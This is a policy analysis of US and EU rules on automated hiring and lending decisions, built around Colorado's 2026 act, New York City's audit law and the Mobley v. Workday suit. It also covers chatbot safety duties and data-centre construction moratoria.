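| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limits, and how it tested for and reduced discrimination | Uses, data categories, known limits and instructions |

The 2024 act exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme, the assessments and the public statement. It didn't require anyone to get an outside bias audit.

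The two laws also cover different organisations. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new act drops exemptions for banks and credit unions, while EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises it for exempting many likely users of these tools. Both are right, because the new act covers a bank's lending decisions but largely exempts health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except as employers. It also treats insurers subject to a separate Colorado statute as already compliant. The act covers decisions about public benefits, but the state's Department of Law wrote in October that it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Since governments decide most benefit claims, that part of the act may cover very little.

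### One rejected applicant under both laws

Elena, who lives in Denver, applies to Dunmore after three years at home with a child. The model scores her application 58 out of 100, and recruiters read only those that score 71 or more. The model counted a five-year career break because it missed a part-time job on the second page of her CV.

The 2024 act would have required Dunmore to tell her about the tool before the decision. After the rejection, Dunmore would have had to give her the principal reasons, let her correct the error and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The act would also have required Dunmore to assess whether a penalty for career breaks could disadvantage women, check each year whether the tool was discriminating, and report any discrimination it found. The attorney general could have demanded the assessment.

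Under the new act, Elena may see only a link on the careers page before she applies. Within 30 days of the decision, Dunmore must tell her that it rejected her, what part the tool played, how to get more information and what her rights are. She can have the five-year gap corrected to three years, but she can't demand a correction to her score of 58, because a score isn't a fact about her. If Dunmore grants a review, the reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and must consider her application rather than default to the score.

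Her right to that review depends on what is commercially reasonable. The state's final rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, list factors such as the harm to the consumer, the cost and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). If 5% of Dunmore's 3,600 rejected applicants (180 people) ask and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 60 hours and cost $2,400 at $40 an hour. If everyone asks, they take 1,200 hours and cost $48,000. Dunmore would struggle to justify refusing 180 requests but might be able to justify refusing 3,600.

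Neither act requires Dunmore to keep a job open for her in the meantime. A lender can reconsider a loan a month later, but a shop may have filled its vacancies by then. For hiring, a legislature could require a shorter deadline, or make the employer consider an applicant whose challenge succeeds for the next vacancy.

### How much the notice has to explain

The new act requires Dunmore to describe the decision and the tool's role, but doesn't expressly require it to give Elena the reasons for her rejection. The attorney general's office tried to fill this gap with its August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which would have required companies to state the principal reasons in specific terms. "Credit score and length of employment" would have been specific enough, but a reference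 to the company's "internal standards or policies" would not.

If a score or an inference was among the main reasons, the notice would also have had to disclose it and identify the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects an applicant because its tool has inferred her socioeconomic status from her work history and where she lives. Disclosing this would help someone who suspected discrimination, since location can be a proxy for race.

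Under that draft, an employer that couldn't explain how a tool reached its result would have broken the rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded that employers couldn't use a tool for hiring in Colorado if its vendor couldn't supply reasons for each output. This standard is demanding for a large language model, because the fluent reason it can write for giving Elena 58 points may not describe the computation that produced the score. A simple formula that deducts ten points for each year out of work is much easier to explain, even if it's a worse way to hire.

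The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026) objected that parts of the August draft went beyond the statute and were unworkable. The department revised the notice requirements in October, so employers should base their notices on the adopted text, not the many summaries of the first draft.

### When a tool counts

A tool comes under the new act only if it "materially influences" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Goodwin thinks this threshold is probably lower than the 2024 act's "substantial factor", but the definitions are closer than the labels suggest. The 2024 act required the AI's output to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome, whereas the new act requires the output to actually affect it.

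Dunmore's 3,600 automatic rejections are covered under any interpretation. The 400 applications that recruiters read are harder to classify, because each has the model's score at the top. If a recruiter reads the whole application and then rejects someone with 74 points, it is unclear whether the score influenced her.

Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes two standards on which the state asked for comments in August. The first was based on whether the recruiter saw the score first, whether her decision matched it and whether she exercised independent judgement. The second was based on whether the score played a much smaller role than the other information, and whether she had the expertise and authority to decide differently. Byte Back expected companies to find the second easier to satisfy. Under either standard, a company that wanted to stay outside the act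 would have to document what its recruiters did, and it is hard to tell from such records whether the recruiters used their own judgement.

The technology trade group CCIA had wanted a higher threshold. Its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) compared the act unfavourably with California's privacy rules, which cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The October draft moved closer to California's standard but added a presumption that companies could rebut, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI* (2026).

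If a law covers only tools that heavily influence a decision, a company can easily avoid it by adding a recruiter who rarely disagrees with the tool. Covering tools that barely affect decisions, however, means applicants receive so many notices that they stop reading them. For tools that score or rank people, a reasonable compromise is to presume that the tool influenced the decision unless the company shows otherwise, because the company holds the evidence about how its staff used the score.

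### Arguments for and against Colorado's change

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, National Law Review reported at the time. The replacement came from a bipartisan committee and passed with broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

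Supporters of the change can argue that the old duty of care duplicated Colorado's anti-discrimination statute, which already applied to Dunmore, and that an ordinary employer could only guess which risks a court would later call "reasonably foreseeable". They can add that impact assessments cost money even when the tool does no harm. Goodwin sees the change as part of a wider shift from comprehensive AI laws to narrower ones, and cites the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own.

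EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the legislature removed many important safety and testing requirements, leaving people with limited rights that only the attorney general can enforce. Goodwin expects companies to do much of the testing anyway. Developers and deployers can still be liable for discrimination, and the new act largely prevents them from shifting that liability to each other by contract. Each therefore has a reason to collect evidence that it took care.

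That incentive depends on someone bringing a discrimination claim, and Elena is unlikely to bring one if she can't see how the tool treated other women. The incentive may even discourage testing, because a bad result that Dunmore ignored would help her lawyers. The legislature budgeted for only 0.4 of an extra full-time employee to implement the act, so the state probably won't look for patterns of discrimination itself.

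The old act's yearly check for discrimination was probably its most useful part, and a legislature could keep it without the rest. The law could require Dunmore to calculate pass rates by sex and race once a year, wherever it has the data, and give them to the attorney general on request. That would cost far less than a full impact assessment. An employer with few applicants should be able to combine several years' results, since pass rates from small samples are unreliable.

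### Other models

Texas took the narrowest approach to discrimination. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. The act would cover a Dunmore manager who told the model to reject women, but not one who never checked its results. Ordinary employment law still applies there, so the act adds little for an applicant like Elena.

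Illinois focuses on results. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, also in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment covers only employment, not lending or housing.

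One of California's two sets of rules on automated decisions, issued under its civil-rights law, took effect in October 2025. It confirms that the ban on employment discrimination applies to automated systems and requires employers to keep those systems' data for four years. It doesn't require anti-bias testing, but it gives employers a direct reason to test by making testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

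California's privacy regulations add individual rights from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's act takes effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) compares the two. Californians get a right to opt out of automated decisions, which Coloradans don't have, although a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. Colorado's act also covers insurance and public benefits, and it requires developers to give deployers documentation.

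The EU's AI Act regulates recruitment software more like a product. The developer must manage risks, check the quality of the training data and design the system for human oversight before selling it, and the employer must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

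Of the proposals in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act is closest to what Colorado abandoned. It would prohibit algorithms that cause disparate impacts in important decisions and require independent evaluation before and after deployment.

### Chatbots and deception

Some consumer duties have nothing to do with discrimination. For example, a law on consequential decisions won't protect a lonely teenager who believes a chatbot loves her, because she hasn't been refused anything.

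The simplest duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Colorado's 2024 act required this for any AI system intended to interact with consumers, unless it was obvious that the system was AI. SB 26-189 dropped the requirement, but a separate Chatbot Safety Act, HB 26-1263, imposes a similar duty on conversational AI services from 1 January 2027. Some business-focused services are exempt, so the new duty may not cover every customer-service bot that the old one did.

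Disclosure alone does little for users who become attached to a chatbot even though they know it is software. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes the act's duties beyond disclosure. Operators must estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a protocol for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. They may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services.

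Estimating ages is the hardest of these. Children can lie about their date of birth, and demanding identity documents makes every adult give up some privacy. Colorado's August draft discouraged operators from relying on either method alone. Software that guesses age from behaviour makes mistakes. If it wrongly classified 5% of a million adult users as minors, 50,000 people would lose features or have to prove their age. A drafter should specify how those users can prove their age and what the company must delete afterwards.

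The draft also dealt with a loophole in rules based on the length of a conversation. It would have counted a regular exchange as continuous even when the user paused or opened a new chat, so an operator's duties wouldn't reset every time a teenager started a new chat.

Existing federal and state consumer law forbids AI companies from making claims that are likely to mislead people about something that matters to them. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. If Larkfield advertised its hiring tool as free of bias without testing it, a regulator could make a similar case. These laws are less effective when a company never mentions its scoring tool, because it has made no false claim about it, and a notice duty fills that gap.

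Connecticut's SB 5 (2026) combines several of these duties, including safeguards for companion chatbots and notice of automated employment decisions. Combining them saves a legislature time, but drafters need to write the definitions carefully because a chatbot that interviews job applicants could come under both sets of rules.

### Dividing duties between the developer and the deployer

Suppose Larkfield sells access to its general-purpose model to Pellworth, a software company. Pellworth adds instructions for scoring CVs and sells the result as a hiring product to Dunmore, which chooses the cut-off score. Any of the three could cause the disparity between men and women.

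Dunmore's cut-off alone can determine whether the tool passes the four-fifths test. With a cut-off of 71, 50 of the 100 men and 18 of the 60 women passed, a ratio of 0.6. If 90 men and 48 women scored at least 50, a cut-off of 50 would give pass rates of 90% and 80%, a ratio of 0.89. Larkfield and Pellworth can't certify that the product is free of disparate impact without knowing which cut-off each customer will use. Dunmore can measure the result but can't tell whether Larkfield's training data or Pellworth's instructions caused it.

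Under Colorado law, Dunmore owes the duties to applicants, even if a vendor runs the tool on its behalf. Pellworth is a developer because it sells a hiring product, so it must give Dunmore documentation and notify it of important updates. The August draft called companies in Pellworth's position "midstream developers" and would have required them to make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documents and pass them on.

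Whether Larkfield is also a developer depends on what it intended and what it knows. It is one if it marketed its model for use in hiring products, but not if Pellworth built the model into its product without Larkfield's actual knowledge. This rule protects companies that can't track what thousands of customers do with a general-purpose model, but it also gives Larkfield a reason not to ask how its customers use the model.

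The gap is widest when Dunmore scores CVs with a general assistant that Larkfield never sold for hiring, because Larkfield then owes it no documents. The act requires Dunmore to pass on details of the tool and its data only if the developer has supplied the necessary information, so Elena may learn less because Dunmore chose an unsuitable tool. The August draft would have reduced this problem by ruling that an employer was non-compliant if it couldn't explain its tool's result.

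Liability for discrimination follows a similar division. Under SB 26-189, courts allocate fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended or agreed. A contract that makes Pellworth pay for Dunmore's own discrimination is void. Goodwin reads the act as ruling out joint and several liability, under which a victim could collect the full amount from either company, but the text provides only that the act doesn't create such liability beyond what existing law permits.

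In the EU, by contrast, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, for example by using it to rank job applicants, takes on the developer's duties. This would stop Dunmore from benefiting from its choice of tool, but a supermarket chain can't document training data it has never seen.

A drafter can avoid some of these problems by assigning each task to the company that has the information to do it. Larkfield can document its model's known limitations and answer specific questions from firms that build on it. Pellworth can test its product at several cut-offs before selling it. Dunmore can compare the results for its own applicants at the cut-off it uses. Under Colorado's act, Dunmore must keep records for three years to demonstrate compliance, but it has no duty to compare outcomes, so those records need not include pass rates for men and women.

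## Enforcing civil-rights duties

If Dunmore's tool discriminates, the evidence may stay in the company's records until an official demands them or an applicant sues. American law offers four main ways to enforce civil-rights duties.

| Route | Who finds the violation | Who has to prove what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general (Colorado) | State lawyers, mostly from complaints | The state proves that the company broke a notice, correction or review duty | Up to $20,000 per violation, or an injunction |
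| Civil-rights agency (Illinois) | The worker who files a charge, then the agency's investigators | The worker or agency shows a discriminatory effect; the employer tries to justify it | Compensation and orders to the employer |
| City consumer agency (New York City) | Applicants who complain, and the agency's own reviewers | The city proves that the law covers the tool and that the audit or notice is missing | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
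| Private suit under Title VII | Applicants and their lawyers | The applicant proves that a practice caused a disparity; the employer proves that it is job-related | Back pay and court orders; damages only for intentional discrimination |

### Attorneys general and civil-rights agencies

According to National Law Review, only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new act on automated decisions, and violations carry fines of up to $20,000 each. If Dunmore sent no explanation to any of its 3,600 rejected applicants, and a court counted each one as a separate violation, the fines could total up to $72 million.

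In practice, Dunmore might pay nothing. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A company that cures the violation in that time faces no civil penalty, although the state can still seek an injunction against future violations, according to a legislative note from the Colorado General Assembly. Dunmore could overlook the duty for a year, send 3,600 late notices when the state's letter arrived, and owe nothing, even though other people would have the jobs by then. The state could argue that a late notice cures very little, since the act allows time to cure only where a cure is possible.

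Proving a breach of these duties is fairly easy once someone investigates, because the state only has to show that Dunmore didn't send the notice, not that the tool was biased. But any penalty goes to the state, so Elena, the applicant whose career break was misread, would have to bring a discrimination claim to get compensation.

Illinois put its rules on AI in employment into its Human Rights Act, so a worker can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights. The department's investigators are used to analysing evidence of discrimination, while those in a consumer-protection office may not be. Failing to notify workers is itself a civil-rights violation (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026), so a charge can succeed without statistics on bias. The department was supposed to specify what the notice must contain. Its draft rules would have required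 annual notices to current employees, among other things (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026), but by June 2026 it had postponed the rulemaking, so employers must give notice without final rules on how to do it.

Connecticut's SB 5 also amends the state's human-rights statute. An employer can't defend itself by saying that software made the decision, but a court or the state's commission may consider evidence that the employer tested the software for bias. This gives employers a reason to test even though SB 5 doesn't require an audit.

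### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law of this kind. The city enacted it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor each year to compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. At a fine of $1,500 a day, one violation lasting a year could cost an employer $547,500.

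The law doesn't set a minimum result. An employer whose tool fails the four-fifths test still complies if it publishes the failing ratio, though it may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. Publicity was meant to lead job seekers to avoid employers with biased tools and to push employers towards fairer ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also left auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

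Under the city's rules, the law covers an AI hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An earlier proposal would have covered most AI hiring tools, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Dunmore's automatic rejections would clearly be covered. If its recruiters read every application and treated the score as one factor among several, Dunmore could decide that the law didn't apply, and no one outside the company could easily tell whether it was right.

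In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask for corrections. They counted 18 employers with published audits and 13 with published notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

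The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Employers may also have sent their notices by email, where the students couldn't see them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because nobody knows how many use a covered tool. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

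One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even without enforcement. Avoiding them could help or harm applicants, depending on whether the recruiters who replaced the software were less or more biased than it was.

The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market failed that test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These clients may have preferred a small risk of a city fine to giving evidence to a plaintiff's lawyer. The study can't prove that withheld audits explain the good results, and its sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it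 provides little evidence about employers such as supermarkets.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Its staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

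The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, including problems with the auditors' independence and methods. All 32 had already published audits, so neither review could have found an employer that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

The agency answered that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and too few resources to do much more than respond to complaints. But the lack of complaints was weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls had been misrouted. The agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why so few people complained, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

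New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) now has more money and staff under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and notes that he can issue subpoenas. In September 2026, the agency won a $131.5 million settlement from DoorDash over delivery workers' pay (Mondaq, *Landmark DoorDash Settlement Confirms NYC DCWP's Aggressive Enforcement Posture*). This shows it can take on a large company, but it doesn't appear to have brought a comparable case over a hiring tool. Underpayment is easier to notice than hiring software, which rejected applicants usually can't see.

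### Mobley v. Workday

Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of an agency's priorities. The most important such suit so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, the first broad challenge to AI screening software in an American court.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He says that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in some cases within hours. Suing Workday instead of the employers created a legal problem, because employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers and Workday had never considered hiring him.

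He answered that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents, and deciding which applicants to reject is traditionally an employer's job. He argued that if employers delegated that job to Workday's software, Workday should be liable for how it was done. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, as ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* recounts. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she didn't decide whether Workday was an agent or whether its software discriminated.

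In the next major ruling, on 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action under federal age-discrimination law, so that applicants could be told about the case. In a collective action, people with similar claims choose to join one case. This one was open to people who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 while aged 40 or older, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 15,000 people joined.

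On 22 June 2026, Lin refused most of Workday's request to dismiss the expanded complaint. She let applicants outside California sue under that state's discrimination law because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening tools from its headquarters there, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. She also allowed a claim that the software relied on proxies such as employment gaps, which can disadvantage people who have been ill. Lin had not decided whether a class action could go ahead, although ITPro reported that it would.

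The plaintiffs suing Workday asked the judge in September to certify classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class action normally includes everyone who fits the definition without requiring them to sign up, so these classes could cover millions of people. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that if she breaks up the age group, the people who joined it could still sue individually.

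Group cases matter because proving a claim can cost more than any one person lost. Suppose an applicant lost $10,000 in wages and a statistical expert costs $100,000. Suing alone wouldn't make sense, but 1,000 applicants with the same claim could pay the expert $100 each.

Workday's best argument is that its customers configure the software differently and make their own decisions. This is a serious point because Dunmore's cut-off alone determined whether its tool passed the four-fifths test. The plaintiffs argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that design disadvantages a protected group.

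Workday also argues that there is no evidence its tools ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It says that 112 of the employers had turned on one of the challenged features and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants to both groups reported the same rejections or silence. That may well be true, but applicants can't tell from a rejection email whether the employer had turned on such a feature. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data from Workday and others didn't include it. A statute could prevent both problems by requiring employers to record which tools scored each applicant and to keep the demographic data needed to test those tools.

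### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, gave disparate impact claims low priority and directed federal agencies to reconsider pending cases. The agencies then began to remove the disparate impact rules.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, such as universities and police departments. The Department of Justice (2025) was the first to remove disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect and without seeking public comment beforehand. The Department of Transportation made a matching change. The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals couldn't sue to enforce these rules, so once an agency drops them, nobody else can enforce them against the organisations it funds.

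The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed with a rule on credit. The rule, dated 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July, removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau adopted it as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

The administration argues mainly from the wording of the statutes. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the bureau reads a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a trait as covering different treatment because of that trait, but not practices that merely have unequal effects. The Justice Department makes a similar argument about Title VI and adds that its old rules raised constitutional concerns and compliance costs. In the executive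 order, the administration contends that fear of liability pushes companies to balance their results by race, and that doing so is itself unequal treatment.

The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had accepted the effects test in credit for 50 years, and that the regulation had cited Congress's intent since 1977. Critics can also answer the argument about racial balancing by pointing out that employers can defend practices the job requires, and that Dunmore could narrow its gap by ignoring irrelevant career breaks, without considering anyone's race or sex. The administration's concern has some merit where an employer would spend more on proving necessity than on adjusting the numbers. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement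 Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

An executive order can't amend a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so Elena can still use it against Dunmore, although she will probably get less help from federal officials. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act, the Fair Housing Act and state discrimination laws also remain in force. If a lender's software refuses someone a mortgage, they can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, but someone refused a car loan needs either a helpful state law or a court that rejects the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with their own strict rules.

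### Experiments on language models

Researchers can test a hiring tool for bias by giving it the same CV under different names. If the scores differ, the names caused the difference, since nothing else changed.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that signalled sex and race. The models gave women higher scores than similar men and gave Black men lower scores than similar white men. At a realistic cut-off, the gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

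*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps when the hiring task included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but failed here. Karvonen and Marks reported separately that the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

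The two studies differ on which racial group the models favour, so an employer can't assume that it knows which group a tool will favour, or that a result from one set of instructions applies to another. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the method will stay useful longer than the numbers.

A law based on individual notices wouldn't have revealed either effect. Elena could learn that software gave her 58 points, but not what it would have given the same CV under a man's name. An explanation wouldn't have helped if the model's stated reasons never mentioned sex.

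Even the kind of audit New York City requires could miss a three-point gap in pass rates. If a tool passes 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.94, which looks fine. If it passes 10% and 7%, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.7. Such an audit also compares real applicants, whose qualifications differ, so it can't separate the effect of a name from that of experience. An agency could run the name-swapping test itself if the law let it demand access to the tool with the employer's actual settings.

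### Repairing the weak points

New York City's law lets employers decide privately whether it covers them. A better rule would require every employer above a certain size to file an annual list of its hiring software and give a reason for each tool it considers exempt. Officials could then see which employers had filed nothing, and an employer that wrongly claimed an exemption would have made a false statement that officials could check.

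Applicants also need to know which tool an employer used. There have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools, possibly because many applicants don't know that employers use them, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices to include the tool's trade name, so people rejected by different employers could discover that the same product had scored them all.

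Human review is harder to fix. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between equally qualified candidates of different races. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose each group at about the same rate. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time. The participants had no real job to fill, so professional recruiters might be more careful, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications also has less time.

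A regulator can't tell from a log entry marked "reviewed by a human" whether the reviewer obeyed Colorado's rule against defaulting to the score. The regulator could require Dunmore to test this by mixing 50 applications with deliberately wrong scores into a reviewer's normal work. If she corrects 45 of them, she is probably reviewing the applications properly, but if she corrects only five, she is probably just approving the software's decisions.

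## Pausing data-centre construction

Officials can usually tell when a company is breaking a pause on data-centre construction, because a 100-megawatt data centre typically takes a year or more to build and needs land, a power supply and a great deal of equipment. A careless review of job applications is much easier to hide. The harder part of writing a construction pause is deciding which projects to stop and what has to happen before they can restart.

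Pauses spread quickly in 2026. In March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders counted more than 100 local moratoria nationwide and proposals for statewide moratoria in 12 states. By September, according to Henry's *Lame duck data center legislation?* (2026), Ohio alone had more than 100 active moratoria, and legislators in 16 states were considering bans.

### Choosing which projects to stop

| Pause | Projects covered | What stops | Length or exit |
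|---|---|---|---|
| New York, governor's order (July 2026) | 50 megawatts (MW) or more | State environmental permits to build or expand | About a year; ends when the state completes its study |
| New York, legislature's bill (not yet signed) | 20 MW or more | State permits for new data centres | One year |
| Maine (vetoed in April 2026) | 20 MW or more | New data centres | 18 months |
| Texas (August 2026) | Data centres that need the grid | Grid approvals | Until the state completes an audit |
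| Oregon (October 2026) | New and expanded data centres | State environmental permits | Governor expects new laws early in 2027 |
| Groton, Connecticut | More than 5,000 square feet | New data centres | One year, then a ban above 12,500 square feet |
| Coweta County, Georgia | Data centres | New projects | 180 days |
| Monterey Park, California | Data centres | New projects | Ban with no exit condition |
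| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | AI use at scale, or more than 20 MW with certain equipment | Construction and upgrades, including unfinished work | Until Congress passes laws that end it |

New York's order counts the power a site can use, so Larkfield couldn't avoid it by promising to run its 100-megawatt site at 40 megawatts. Groton used floor area, which is easy for a planning office to check but a poor guide to electricity use. If a rack of servers takes up 30 square feet, including its share of the aisles, a 5,000-square-foot building holds about 167 racks. Ordinary racks at 6 kilowatts each would use about 1 megawatt in total, while racks of AI chips at 100 kilowatts each would use nearly 17 megawatts.

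New York's moratorium on data centres pauses permit applications but does not ban construction. The state's environmental agency must set aside most applications that were incomplete on 14 July, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Local permits are unaffected, so a developer such as Larkfield can still ask a town for zoning approval and be ready to apply to the state when the pause ends. A project that needs no discretionary state environmental permit can go ahead, although many large sites need an air permit for their backup generators.

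A freeze on grid approvals, as in Texas, affects every project that needs the grid, whatever permits it already has, but not a data centre that runs on its own gas turbines. People living near such a data centre could avoid higher bills but get more noise and air pollution.

A ban on construction itself also stops work on half-finished buildings. If a developer had spent $700 million on a $1 billion site when the ban began, it would get no use from that money until the ban ended, and it might bring a property-rights claim. Exempting fully permitted projects avoids this, but encourages developers to rush applications through before the law passes.

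New York's pause may delay only a few projects, but some are very large. The state had 148 data centres in February and six more in planning, according to Pew figures in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). A 500-megawatt project in Genesee County will probably have to wait. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reported that very large electricity users, including data centres, with a combined demand of more than 12,000 megawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May. Developers often apply for more connections than they use, so they would probably have built less than this.

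### Exemptions and length

Exemptions can decide whether a pause becomes law. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt one project that already had approval. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* notes that she would otherwise have signed it. A legislature can cover such a project by exempting projects approved before a set date, which is easier to defend than naming a single site.

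New York exempts data centres used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* adds that the exemption covers certain university facilities, quantum computing and Empire AI, a research consortium. A drafter who copies the exemption should define "research" carefully, or Larkfield could argue that training a new commercial model qualifies.

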